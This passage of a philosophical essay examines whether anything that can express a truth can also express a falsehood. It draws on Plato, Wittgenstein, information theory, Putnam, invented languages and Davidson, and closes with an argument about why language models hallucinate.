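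Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of signalling something so specific only if it were sensitive to information about infections and crows, and it isn't. This may not be enough. If a small dark shape can carry information about food because most such shapes are food, perhaps it can also carry information about uninfected food, since most of the food is presumably uninfected. Karen Neander avoids the problem by holding that the state represents only what the visual system evolved to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her account, a frog makes no error when it snaps at an inedible pellet, but a frog with brain damage does when it snaps at its own leg. Millikan and Neander therefore disagree about which events are errors, though both need some errors to be possible.

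Angela Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories such as Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's struggle to allow for experiences that misrepresent the world in the same way every time. Our experiences of colour may do this, if objects have no colours. This would trouble Millikan because she takes the content of a signal from the occasions when the signal matched the world and its consumers benefited, and a signal that had never matched anything would have no such occasions.

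Millikan's theory requires some true signals in the past, but it doesn't require any false ones. If every beaver's tail slap so far had followed a real danger, the slap would still represent danger, and a later slap without danger would be false.

### Whether natural signs refute Eco

A child can have spots like those of measles without having measles, so a doctor who takes them as a sign of measles can be wrong, as Eco would expect. When the child does have measles, the spots mean measles and can't be false, but only because we wouldn't say they meant measles if the child didn't have it. The spots also don't express a claim. If they turn out to be a drug reaction, the doctor's diagnosis was false, but we don't need to call the spots false too. So natural signs fall outside the principle if we restrict it to signs that express claims, as we already had to do because of single words.

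Eco might not welcome this defence, since he wanted his theory to apply broadly. He could answer that the spots become a sign when a doctor connects them with measles by a rule, and that she can apply the rule to the wrong spots. Natural signs would then fall under the principle and satisfy it.

The tiger's mark is a harder case. If it evolved to inform rivals about the tiger's size, it has a function and so, on a functional account, a content that can be true. Yet a small tiger can't use it to lie, so Eco's principle, taken literally, seems to be wrong about this mark. The version about falsehood still holds, because a tiger standing on a log can leave a false mark. Such marks are normally true because of the size of tigers' bodies, not because of the marks' content.

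A human speaker could be just as reliable, even in a language full of false sentences. Suppose Tom says "The pharmacy is open" only when he has just seen that it is. Then the probability that it is open, given that he says so, is 1, with the same allowances we made for the fuel gauge. His words carry information in Dretske's sense, and Nora can rely on them as she would on smoke as a sign of fire. Similarly, Millikan argues in *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs* that conventional signs which are true in the normal way are also natural signs, at least locally.

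Tom might also avoid error by luck. If he guessed the pharmacy's hours and always happened to be right, he would be a truth-only speaker too. Nora would get a true belief every time she asked him, but on Dretske's account she would never know whether the pharmacy was open. Dretske says that a fortune-teller who correctly predicts someone's future from tea leaves isn't really communicating anything about it unless the arrangement of the leaves depends on what that person will do.

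## Why a sentence that can be true can also be false

Eco's principle takes it for granted that people can say false things. Some Greek thinkers argued that they can't. In Plato's *Euthydemus* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), a travelling teacher of argument called Euthydemus tries to convince a young man, Ctesippus, that nobody can lie. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who speaks says some particular thing.
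2. That thing is one of the things that are.
3. So anyone who speaks says what is.
4. Anyone who says what is tells the truth.
5. So nobody says anything false.

Plato then has Euthydemus add that speaking is a way of doing something, and that nobody can do what is not. Ctesippus replies that a liar does speak about things, only not as they are. This is the right reply, but he doesn't explain how anyone can speak of things as they are not. Socrates asks a more practical question, which he calls clownish: if nobody ever makes a mistake, what have Euthydemus and his brother come to teach? The question embarrasses the brothers but doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

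A version about names appears in Plato's *Cratylus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926). Socrates asks Cratylus to imagine that a stranger shakes his hand and greets him by another man's name, Hermogenes. Cratylus denies that the stranger has said anything false and thinks he has only made a noise, as if he were beating a bronze pot. Socrates replies that someone can show a man a picture of a woman and say "This is your portrait". The picture still shows somebody, but the speaker has applied it to the wrong person, and Socrates thinks people can misapply names in the same way.

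The portrait example works because the speaker both picks out a man and applies a likeness to him. Euthydemus and Cratylus both treat a statement as if it were a long name, whose only function is to pick something out. A name either has a bearer or it doesn't, so a statement that worked the same way would either name a fact and be true, or name nothing and be noise.

### Theaetetus flies

In Plato's *Sophist* (translated by Fowler, 1921), a visitor from Elea explains how a statement differs from a name. A string of verbs, such as "walks runs sleeps", does not make a statement, and neither does a string of nouns, such as "lion stag horse". To make a statement, a speaker has to pick out a subject with a name and say something about it with a verb.

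The visitor then offers two statements about the young man he is talking to, "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus flies". Theaetetus is real and is sitting in front of him. Flying is real too, since birds do it. The second statement is false because it attributes to Theaetetus something other than what is so about him, but it is still about something real. The visitor does agree with Cratylus on one point, that a statement with no subject wouldn't be a statement.

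"Other than what is so" can't just mean different from one thing that is so. Theaetetus is talking as well as sitting, and talking is other than sitting, but "Theaetetus talks" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato's Sophist and Statesman* (2005) compares three readings and favors the one in which "other" means another member of the same range. Large, equal and small form a range of sizes, and motion and rest form a range too. Theaetetus's sitting is a kind of rest, so it excludes flying, which is a kind of motion. On a second reading, flying has to differ from everything that Theaetetus is, including a man, snub-nosed and seated, but Plato's text doesn't suggest that anyone should go through such a list. On the third, "other" means "incompatible", but then Plato would have changed the meaning of a Greek word without telling his readers.

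Whether or not Plato meant this, it explains well why true statements could have been false. "Theaetetus sits" places Theaetetus at one point in a range, and he might have been at another.

### Pictures with two poles

The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein developed a similar idea in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He held that a proposition pictures a possible situation. One of his examples was a model used in a Paris courtroom to represent a car accident. Each toy car stands for a real one, and the arrangement of the toys shows how the real cars were supposedly arranged. A judge can see what the model shows before deciding whether the accident happened that way. Similarly, anyone who understands "The pharmacy is open" knows how things are if it is true, but doesn't need to know whether it is true.

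A language in which only true sentences had meaning would destroy this separation between understanding a sentence and knowing that it is true. Nora would have to find out whether the pharmacy was open before she could tell whether Tom had said anything, and by then she wouldn't need to ask him. Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* contains a related argument. If a proposition made sense only when some other proposition was true, he says, we couldn't form any picture of the world, true or false. Presumably this is because we would have to check the other proposition first, and whether that one made sense might depend on a third. (Mácha's complaint that language models have no propositions draws on this account of what a proposition is.)

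In notes he dictated in 1913, Wittgenstein said that a proposition has two poles, one for the case where it is true and one for the case where it is false. We have to know both to understand the proposition. Hanks (2014) points out in *Bipolarity and Sense in the Tractatus* that the word "poles" never appears in the *Tractatus*, but most commentators think Wittgenstein kept the idea. They usually take it to mean that every proposition must be capable of being true and capable of being false. This is stronger than requiring every proposition to be either true or false, because it excludes propositions that are necessarily true.

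On that reading, the two poles do little more than restate Eco's principle, so they can't support it. Hanks thinks the two capacities follow from something more basic. In his view, a proposition represents two possible states of affairs, one positive and one negative, and presents one of them as actual. He compares this to an arrow, which determines two directions although it points in only one. If he is right, the principle holds because nobody can represent Ann as being in without also fixing what it would be for her not to be in.

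Hanks's reading also explains why negation is less important than it seems. To show the court where the cars were not, a lawyer has to put the toy cars in exactly those positions and say that it didn't happen like this. She could use the same arrangement to say that it did. Wittgenstein accordingly held that nothing in reality corresponds to the word "not", which only reverses the sense of a proposition. *Negation and Reality in Wittgenstein's Tractatus* goes further and proposes that the form a proposition shares with reality is itself something like "A or not A". On either account, "not" uses a contrast that the proposition already contains.

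Speakers can also produce false sentences by recombining the parts of true ones. The British philosopher Gareth Evans made this a requirement on thought, which he called the Generality Constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of other properties G and things *b*. So anyone who can think that Ann is in and that Bob is out can also think that Ann is out and that Bob is in, even if neither has ever been true.

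Philosophers disagree about how strict this requirement should be, and *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. The argument about falsehood needs only some ability to combine "Ann" and "out" that doesn't depend on where Ann is. Falsehood in general may not require even that, because the lights at Eco's watergate can give a false signal although they don't divide into a name and a verb.

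### Ann, Bob and four situations

A sentence that couldn't be false would be useless. Suppose Ann and Bob share an office and each is either in or out, which gives four possible situations. If we know nothing else, we can treat the four as equally likely.

| Sentence | Both in | Only Ann in | Only Bob in | Neither in | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is in and Bob is in | true | false | false | false | 2 bits |
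| Ann is in | true | true | false | false | 1 bit |
| Ann is in or Bob is in | true | true | true | false | 0.42 bits |
| Ann is in or Ann is out | true | true | true | true | 0 bits |

The numbers in the last column come from a formula like the one for Eco's lights:

information in a sentence = log₂(1 / P)

Here P is the probability that the sentence is true. "Ann is in" holds in two of the four situations, so P is 1/2 and the sentence carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) proposed this general approach in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They wanted to use logical probabilities to measure a message's content, whereas engineers had measured how rare the message was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* calls theirs the first detailed theory of this kind.

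The numbers depend on treating the situations as equally likely. If Ann is in on nine days out of ten, "Ann is in" carries only about 0.15 bits and "Ann is out" about 3.3. But a sentence that is true in every situation carries 0 bits whatever the situations' probabilities, because P is then 1. Someone who hears "Ann is in or Ann is out" can't cross out any of the four columns. Wittgenstein made the same point when he wrote that someone who knows that it is either raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather.

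(The formula has a well-known oddity at the other end. "Ann is in and Ann is out" is false in all four situations, so P is 0 and the amount of information comes out as infinite, though nobody could learn anything from it. To be any use, a sentence has to rule out some of the situations and leave at least one.)

The table describes sentence-types, which people can repeat on different occasions. A speaker can be informative without ever saying anything false, just as the watergate machine can be informative without ever lighting the wrong pair. A receptionist who says "Ann is in" only when she can see Ann at her desk never uses the sentence falsely, but she still tells each caller that the situation isn't one of the two in which it would be false.

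In fact, her errors would make her less informative. Suppose a careless colleague answers every question about Ann with "Ann is in" or "Ann is out" and is right nine times in ten, wherever Ann is. Before calling, a person has 1 bit of uncertainty about Ann. After hearing the colleague's answer he still has

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the answer has given him only about 0.53. The careful receptionist gives him the whole bit. A sentence must be able to be false if it is to inform anyone about Ann, but it informs them best if nobody ever uses it when it is false.

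A sentence can even be true every time it is used because of what it means. "I am speaking" is true whenever someone says it aloud. But the speaker could have kept quiet, so the sentence doesn't hold in every situation, and a person in the next room can still learn something from hearing it.

### Arithmetic, a language without "not", and a list

The equation 97 × 89 = 8,633 is true whether Ann and Bob are in or out, and it would be true in any other situation we added to the table, so it seems that it couldn't have been false. Wittgenstein, much like Eco, denied that equations are genuine propositions. But if this one is simply true, then not every sentence that can be true can also be false. The claim still holds for languages, because the notation for correct equations also allows false ones, such as 2 + 2 = 5.

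Giving the equation 0 bits is also strange, because a pupil who can't do the multiplication learns something from the answer. Logical probabilities cover only logically possible situations, and the product could never have been, say, 8,623. But the pupil didn't know that, and before she saw the answer, 8,623 and 8,633 may have seemed equally likely to her. She learned from the correct equation which one to reject. So even in arithmetic, what she learns depends on a false alternative that she could have stated and believed.

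A language can state falsehoods even if it has no word for "not". Suppose its only words are "Ann", "Bob", "is in" and "and". While Ann and Bob are both in, all its sentences are true. When Bob goes to lunch, "Bob is in" and "Ann is in and Bob is in" become false, although the language hasn't changed. When Ann leaves too, every sentence is false, and a speaker who wants to assert only truths has to keep quiet. Adding "not" guarantees that the language has both a true sentence and a false one in every situation, because exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true. A speaker who wants to assert only truths is therefore better off with the word, since there is always something true to say.

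Limiting a language to sentences that are true now does not make falsehood impossible. Suppose that at noon on Tuesday Ann is in and Bob is out, and we declare that "Ann is in" and "Bob is out" are the whole language. When Bob comes back at one o'clock, "Bob is out" becomes false. If we add a time, "Bob is out at noon on Tuesday" will never become false, but it would have been false if Bob had eaten at his desk, and it is informative only because it rules that out.

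We could instead have someone watch the office and cross out each sentence as it becomes false. The list would then contain only truths, but through her work rather than the grammar. She would be a truth-only speaker using sentences that can be false. Invented languages that are supposed to exclude falsehood by their grammar also need some way to track what Bob does. If the list would have had the same two lines whatever happened, a reader could learn nothing about the office from it, just as a driver learns nothing about his petrol from a stuck gauge.

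### Making any consistent text true

So far the words have kept their meanings while the situations changed. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam considered what happens if we change the meanings instead. Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) draws philosophical conclusions from theorems about first-order logic, which is the logic of words such as "and", "not", "every" and "some" applied to individual things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, his argument begins with an ideal theory, one that has passed every test we could think of. Suppose that the theory is consistent, that we can write it in first-order logic, and that the world is infinite, as the theory says it is. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

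1. Every consistent theory in first-order logic has a model, which is a collection of objects together with an interpretation of the theory's words that makes all its sentences true of those objects.
2. A theory of this sort with an infinite model also has a model with exactly as many objects as the world contains.
3. We can pair the objects in that model one to one with the things in the world.
4. We can then let each word apply to the things paired with the objects it applied to in the model.
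5. On this interpretation, the theory is true of the world.

These steps do not require the theory to be good. They would work equally well with a consistent text full of errors, if it met the other conditions.

In the office example, suppose a text consists of "Ann is in" and "Bob is out", but Ann is out and Bob is in. If we let "Ann" name Bob and "Bob" name Ann, both sentences are true. If the text is "Ann is in" and "Bob is in", and the office is empty, we can make both sentences true by letting "in" apply to people who are out. We can't reinterpret a text to make it true if it contains both "Ann is in" and "Ann is not in", because "not" keeps its meaning throughout. A text with the claim that Ann, Bob and Carol are three different people also couldn't be true in a world that contained only two things, so the argument needs an assumption about the size of the world.

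PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* describes a simpler argument, in which "cat" applies to cherries. If we change what every other word refers to in a matching way, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. This suggests that a complete list of the true sentences wouldn't settle whether "cat" means cats. Putnam thought this result was absurd, and he rejected metaphysical realism because he thought it had this consequence. Metaphysical realists hold that the world is as it is independently of our theories, so even an ideal theory might be false.

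If reinterpretation is always possible, a chatbot's makers could make any false answer true by announcing a new interpretation, but users would no longer learn what they had asked. For each of the four situations in the office, some interpretation makes "Ann is in" true. If we can choose the interpretation after looking, the sentence is true in all four situations and carries 0 bits, so Nora can't use it to decide whether to go and see Ann. She can learn something from it only if the interpretation was settled before anyone checked who was there, and on a settled interpretation the sentence can be false.

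Philosophers disagree about what settles which interpretation of a word is correct. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, Putnam later wrote that his argument wasn't faulty, but that we should reject the assumptions it rested on, which almost everyone since Descartes had shared, including his critics. Bas van Fraassen accepts that the argument is correct, but thinks it stops seeming paradoxical once we consider who uses a language and how. When Nora asks in English whether Ann is in, she is asking about Ann, without choosing among possible interpretations of the name. If the receptionist says yes while Ann is at lunch, she has told Nora something false.

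## Languages and speakers that could not be wrong

If people could state truths but not falsehoods in some language, Eco's principle would be false. Philosophers and novelists have described several candidates, and a few ordinary English sentences seem to work this way too. But most of the invented languages exclude something other than falsehood, such as lies, nonsense or slips in calculation.

### Leibniz's calculus and Wilkins's tables

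The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to create what he called a universal characteristic, a written language in which people could reason about any subject by calculating. As Leibniz explained in *The True Method*, written in about 1677, mathematicians have avoided error better than other scholars because they can test their results with nothing but ink and paper. Anyone who doubts that 1,677 × 365 = 612,105 could lay out 365 piles of 1,677 stones and count them all, but it is much easier to check the symbols. One such check is casting out nines, in which we add up the digits of each number until only one digit is left:

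1,677 → 1 + 6 + 7 + 7 = 21 → 2 + 1 = 3

365 → 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 → 1 + 4 = 5

3 × 5 = 15 → 1 + 5 = 6

612,105 → 6 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 5 = 15 → 1 + 5 = 6

The last two results have to match if the multiplication is right. (They can also match when it is wrong. Someone who swaps two digits and writes 612,015 gets 6 as well.)

Leibniz wanted symbols that would express every thought as precisely as numerals express numbers. Two people who disagreed about medicine or politics could then take up their pens and say "Let us calculate". *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012; first published in French in 1901) collects his boldest claims for the project, including that a fallacy would stand out on the page like a spelling mistake. Leibniz wrote in a letter of 1675 that we could not err even if we wanted to, and in 1678 that nobody could use these characters to write the "chimeras" that even their own authors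 don't understand. This would be a truth-only language if, as Couturat concludes, nobody could even formulate a false proposition in it because the mismatch between the signs would immediately alert the writer.

Leibniz makes a more modest promise in *The True Method*, that people who wrote in the language would not go wrong provided they avoided errors of calculation and grammar. They could also reason only from the information they had, which would have to come from experience. Suppose Tom starts from "The pharmacy shuts at six on Saturdays" and "It is three o'clock on Saturday", and calculates that the pharmacy is open. If it actually shuts at noon, his conclusion is false even though he made no error in calculating it.

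Even when a claim can be checked without experience, calculation can expose it as false only if people can write it in the language. In 1679 Leibniz experimented with giving each concept a number. If *animal* is 2 and *rational* is 3, then *human* is 2 × 3 = 6, because he took a human to be a rational animal. "Every human is an animal" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. "Every animal is a human" is false because 2 isn't divisible by 6, but we had to write the claim in numbers to find this out. Leibniz seems to have accepted this. According to Couturat, he argued against Thomas Hobbes that people can freely choose their signs, but not which combinations of those signs are then true or false. So the characteristic would exclude nonsense and make miscalculation easy to spot, but people could still write many falsehoods in it.

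John Wilkins, a founding member of the Royal Society, had published a different plan in 1668, in *An essay towards a real character, and a philosophical language*. Engel, Loughnane and Williams (2016), in *John Wilkins, An Essay towards a Real Character (1668)*, present it as a response to the rhetorical excess, irregular grammar and arbitrary words of English. Wilkins first had to list everything that needed a name. He sorted these things into tables, grouping herbs, for example, by their leaves, flowers and seed vessels. He then built each word from the thing's place in the tables, so *de* is an element, *deb* is fire and *deba* is a flame.

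This prevents some ambiguity, but mistakes in the tables also end up in the words. Wilkins put whales among the fish, so anyone who used his word for a whale implied that it was a fish, even in a sentence that was otherwise true. He demonstrated the language by translating the Lord's Prayer and the Creed. An atheist could understand his Creed and think it false, so the language can express disputed claims whichever side is right. Leibniz admired the scheme but thought it was as inferior to his own as the signs of chemistry were to those of algebra, because nobody could calculate with it.

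### Horses with no word for lying

The last part of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), *A Voyage to the Country of the Houyhnhnms*, is set in a country governed by rational horses whose language has no word for lying or falsehood. A note in the Owl Eyes edition takes this as a symbol of their honesty, which seems fair, but honesty doesn't protect them from error. Gulliver tells the horse he lives with, whom he calls his master, that he came across the sea in a wooden vessel. The master replies that Gulliver must be mistaken or have "said the thing which was not", so the horses can talk about falsehood, though they need a phrase to do it. The master is himself wrong when he adds that there can't be a country beyond the sea.

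In the next chapter of the Standard Ebooks text, the master explains why lying makes no sense to him. Speech, he says, is for understanding one another and learning facts, and a liar leaves his listener worse off than if he knew nothing, because the listener now believes that something white is black. The argument is good, but it applies equally to honest mistakes, since a young horse who learned geography from the master would also end up worse off than if he knew nothing.

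As another safeguard, the horses affirm or deny something only when they are certain of it, and the master can hardly understand what Gulliver means by an "opinion". This rule of abstention would make them say only true things if they were never certain of anything false, but the master was certain of something false about the sea.

The horses also allow each other to be misled. Gulliver looks like the brutish, humanlike Yahoos of that country, but the neighbours can hardly believe he is one because his body has a different covering. When his master discovers that the covering is clothing, he agrees to keep the secret and does so until the clothes wear out. Only their upbringing, therefore, keeps the horses from lying, since nothing in their grammar prevents it.

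### The Hosts of Embassytown

China Miéville's novel *Embassytown* (2011) comes closer to describing a truth-only language. On a distant planet, humans live among the Ariekei, whom they call Hosts. The Hosts' language, called simply Language, doesn't allow them to lie or use metaphors. They can use similes, but only if the thing they compare themselves to is real. London Review of Books' *Monsters You Pay to See* gives the example of a rock that was broken and cemented together, which the Hosts can say they are like only because it exists. Avice, the narrator, is a simile too. When she was a child, the Hosts arranged an unpleasant experience for her so that they could compare themselves to the girl who was hurt in darkness and ate what was given her.

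Reviewers describe the restriction differently. *Language and Monsters*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, says Hosts can say only what is empirically true. *A New World for Author and Tale* (2011), a review on Tor.com, says they can't even think anything untrue, and Turner says they can re-present only what has happened. One could also read the novel as saying only that Hosts can't say what they don't believe, which would rule out lies but not honest errors.

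Suppose a Host sees the pharmacist unlock the door in the morning but doesn't see him lock it again at noon. At three o'clock, another Host asks the first whether the pharmacy is open. If Hosts can say whatever they believe, the first will say that it is, and will be wrong. If Hosts can say only what is true, it will be unable to say so. This would be very odd, because it would then know that the pharmacy had shut without being told. It could find out almost anything this way. To learn whether there is a country beyond the sea, it would only have to try saying that there is one. Ten well-chosen attempts could identify one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

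For this to work, something would have to keep track of pharmacies and distant countries for the Host, as the woman with the list did for one office, and a grammar can't do that.

The sentences that Hosts can't say still seem to mean something. At their Festivals of Lies, Hosts compete to come as close as they can to saying something untrue, so they presumably have some idea of what they are trying to say. They also told the humans exactly what should happen to Avice before it happened. It seems that Hosts can represent a situation that isn't real, and even ask for it, but can't assert it. If so, their language can express falsehoods even though they can assert only truths.

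According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, Hosts don't recognise computer-generated Language, however perfect it is, but do recognise a broadcast recording of a living speaker. So if somebody recorded a Host saying "The pharmacy is open" in the morning and played the recording at night, after it had closed, the sentence would give its hearers false information.

### Sentences that make themselves true

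The hardest cases for Eco's principle are sentences like "I am speaking", which come out true whenever anybody says them. The American philosopher David Kaplan analysed another, "I am here now", in *Demonstratives*, which he circulated in the 1970s and published in 1989. In his theory, a context consists of a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world, and the speaker is at that place at that time in that world. The meaning of a sentence is a rule that gives a proposition for each context. For "I am here now", the rule has two consequences:

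- In every context, the proposition is true in the world of that context.
- The same proposition is usually false in some other possible world.

When Nora says "I am here now" on the landing at three o'clock, she says that Nora is on the landing at three o'clock. This would have been false if she had stayed in bed, so what she says is bipolar in Wittgenstein's sense. But if she had stayed in bed and said "I am here now" there, she would have expressed a different proposition, and it would also have been true. "I exist" works in the same way. (Answering machines cause trouble for this theory. People used to record "I am not here now", and callers understood this as true. It seems to follow that "I am here now" would have been false on the same machine. Alan Sidelle called this the answering machine paradox in 1991.)

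Promises are different, because the speaker makes the sentence true by saying it. If Tom says "I hereby promise to fetch your prescription", he is making a promise rather than reporting one, and he has promised even if he doesn't intend to go. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the British philosopher J. L. Austin concluded that such sentences are neither true nor false. If he was right, they aren't counterexamples to a principle about truths. Other philosophers, such as E. J. Lemmon, replied that Tom's sentence is true because he said it.

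On Lemmon's view, though, it may be possible to say such a sentence falsely. Austin imagined a stranger who grabs the bottle at a ship's launch and announces "I name this ship the *Mr Stalin*". The stranger has no authority to name the ship, so he hasn't named it. Similarly, if Nora has already gone downstairs and doesn't hear Tom, it is at least doubtful that he has promised her anything.

Tyler Burge's "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988) describes a purer case, thoughts that make themselves true. One example is *I think, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration*. Nobody can think this without also thinking that writing requires concentration, and that is enough to make the thought true, even if writing doesn't require concentration. "Think" has to mean something like having the idea in mind here, because people can be wrong about what they believe or hope.

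These examples show that a sentence or thought can have content and be true even if no one could use it falsely. So it would be wrong to say that people can express a falsehood with anything they can use to express a truth. As with equations, defenders of Eco could limit the claim to whole languages, or at least to languages in which people can tell each other about the world.

### A language made only of such sentences

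Suppose Tom and Nora speak a language in which nothing they say can be false, and Nora wants to know whether the pharmacy is open. Tom can say "I exist" and "I am here now", but these sentences don't help her. He can promise to go and look, which is useful, but she can't learn from his promise whether the pharmacy is open.

Tom can also say "I am thinking that the pharmacy is open", in Burge's sense. This is true whether the pharmacy is open or shut, so Nora learns nothing about the pharmacy from it. Tom can say it only if he and Nora understand "the pharmacy is open", so the language must include clauses that can be false. Its speakers could therefore represent falsehoods, though they could never assert them on their own. Removing such clauses would leave very little except "I exist", "I am here now" and a few promises.

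Tom might try "I hereby state that the pharmacy is open". If Lemmon was right about promises, this sentence should be true whenever Tom says it, because he does state that the pharmacy is open. But if the pharmacy is shut, he has stated something false. Steven Boër and William Lycan discussed this kind of puzzle in 1980 and called it the "performadox". A chatbot that began every answer with "I hereby state that" would make just as many errors as before.

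The speakers could also use their sentences as a code. Tom and Nora might agree that he will say "I exist" if the pharmacy is open and "I am here now" if it is shut. He can then tell her whether it is open, but he can also give a false signal by saying "I exist" when it is shut, like the wrong pair of bulbs at Eco's watergate. The sentence would still be true in its ordinary meaning, but false in the code.

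Without a code, a listener can learn a little from the fact that someone said a sentence like "I am speaking", but almost nothing more from what the words mean. Rescuers who hear "I am here" from under a collapsed building would learn as much from someone banging on a pipe. People therefore need sentences that can be false if they want to tell each other about pharmacies, or about anything else besides their own speaking and thinking.

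### Being right and seeming right

Some people think that a speaker who couldn't be wrong couldn't be right either. The usual source is section 258 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary every day he has a certain sensation. The diarist can't define "S", and other people can't tell when he has the sensation. He just concentrates on it and resolves to call it "S". Wittgenstein objects that the diarist has nothing that would make his later uses of "S" correct. He concludes that whatever seems right to the diarist is right, which only means that we can't talk about "right" here. A few sections later, Wittgenstein compares a similar way of checking one's memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

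We could try to apply this to any speaker who never goes wrong:

1. If whatever seems right to someone is right, then that person can't really be right about anything.
2. Whatever seems right to an infallible speaker is right.
3. So an infallible speaker can't really be right about anything.

"Whatever seems right is right" can mean two things, which an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart helps to separate. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he describes a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. A perfect scorer in ordinary football might produce an identical score sheet, but he writes down a goal because the ball went in, and the spectators can use the same rule to check him. In scorer's discretion, there is a goal only because the scorer wrote one down, so there was nothing for him to get right.

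The diarist is playing scorer's discretion with his sensations, so line 1 is plausible for him. The perfect football scorer satisfies line 2, but line 1 isn't plausible for him, because whether a goal was scored doesn't depend on what he thinks.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the diary. Some have thought the problem is that the diarist might misremember the sensation. A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that all checking has to stop somewhere, since even someone who consults a timetable has to trust his eyes. Anthony Kenny argued in 1973 that the problem comes earlier, because the diarist hasn't given "S" a meaning that he could then remember or forget. If Kenny is right, the diarist lacks a standard for using "S" correctly, and neither a perfect memory nor a more fallible one would supply it.

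### Davidson and the omniscient speaker

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made a stronger claim in "Thought and Talk" (1975), arguing that nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken. He later gave the example of believing that he has a coin in his pocket. If he empties the pocket and finds no coin, he is surprised because he realises that his earlier belief was false. Davidson thought that a creature unable to distinguish what it believed from what was true would have no beliefs at all. Many philosophers reject this because dogs and babies seem to have beliefs without having any idea of what a belief is. But even if Davidson was right, a believer would only have to understand error, which is possible without ever having been wrong.

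Davidson also argued that we can recognise errors only against a background of agreement. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can decide that he made a mistake about the boat only if we assume he is right about many other things, such as that it is a boat and that it is sailing past. If he seemed to be wrong about everything, we would have no reason to think he was talking about the boat. So the argument limits how much error a speaker can make, but it doesn't show that a speaker must make any.

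In "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics" (1977), Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter who works out what ordinary people mean by finding as much agreement with them as possible. He wanted to show that most of what ordinary people believe is true. Critics have doubted that the argument shows this, but Davidson saw nothing absurd in an interpreter with no false beliefs.

Suppose Olga knows everything and answers every question honestly. Nora asks her whether the pharmacy is open, and Olga says it is shut. Nora understands her and stays at home, which saves her a walk. It would be strange to deny that Olga's answer was true just because she has never made a mistake. She also understands what a mistake is, since she knows about other people's. So the argument from standards can't depend on the speaker having made mistakes.

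Meaning might still require that mistakes be *possible*. Suppose that Olga's knowledge and honesty are part of her nature, so that she couldn't give a false answer. Her words still seem to mean what they did before. She says the pharmacy is shut because it is shut, and she would have said it was open if it had been open. Her answers depend on the facts, just as the perfect football scorer's record depends on where the ball went.

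A critic could object that we can no longer make sense of the standard. We want to say that Olga would have been wrong if she had answered "The pharmacy is open", but we have just supposed that she couldn't have given this answer. On the usual theory of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so it is equally true that she would have been right. This is a real difficulty for a standard that mentions Olga. But the argument needs only a standard by which an answer would count as wrong, and we can state one without mentioning her. As an answer to Nora at three o'clock on that Saturday, the sentence "The pharmacy is open" is true if the pharmacy is open then and false if it isn't. The pharmacy could easily have been open or shut, even if Olga couldn't have given that answer.

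Someone who thinks standards come from a community might want more than this. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke interpreted Wittgenstein as saying that we can call a speaker right or wrong only because other people are ready to accept or correct what she says. Olga can borrow her standard from Nora and Tom, who correct each other all the time, but if everyone were like Olga, nobody would ever have corrected anyone.

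This may not matter. A chess club whose members have never made an illegal move still has rules about how bishops move, and the members can teach them to a beginner. In the same way, a visitor to a town full of Olgas could learn what "The pharmacy is open" means by noticing that they say it only while the door is unlocked. If he then said it when the door was locked, the Olgas would know that he was wrong.

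## Whether language models represent truth and falsehood

Olga said the pharmacy was shut, and she said so because it was shut. A language model's answer comes from numbers that engineers adjusted in training, and it isn't obvious that any of them stand for the pharmacy being open or shut. Yet the argument from signs assumes that a language model represents truth. Hardly anyone would deny that models can print true English sentences. The dispute is about whether anything inside the model stands for a proposition, and whether anything there marks the proposition as true or false.

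### Two problems about truth

Mácha argues in *Language Without Propositions* that current models have no adequate way to represent truth or falsehood, and that this is the main reason they hallucinate. The *truth source problem* is that nobody supplies a model with truths reliably marked as such. Its training text mixes facts with mistakes, users may be wrong or try to mislead it, and the web pages that a search adds to a prompt may also be wrong or misleading. The *truth representation problem* is that a model works with tokens, whereas only propositions are true or false. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a model trained only on truths might still combine their parts into falsehoods, and a model that could represent every proposition would still need a way to find out which were true.

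His argument from the representation problem goes roughly like this:

1. A model that never hallucinates produces only true claims.
2. To produce only true claims, a model must represent truth.
3. To represent truth, it must represent the things that are true, which are propositions.
4. Current models don't represent propositions.
5. So current models can't avoid hallucinating.

Line 2 isn't true of everything that gives correct information. A fuel gauge that never sticks gives only correct readings, and nothing in it stands for truth. Mácha could reply that a gauge reports one quantity, while a chatbot has to work out answers to new questions from facts it already has. He says a model must be able to represent that it is raining to get from "If it rains, the path will be wet" to the conclusion that the path will be wet. This makes line 2 more plausible for chatbots but doesn't prove that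 no other design could work.

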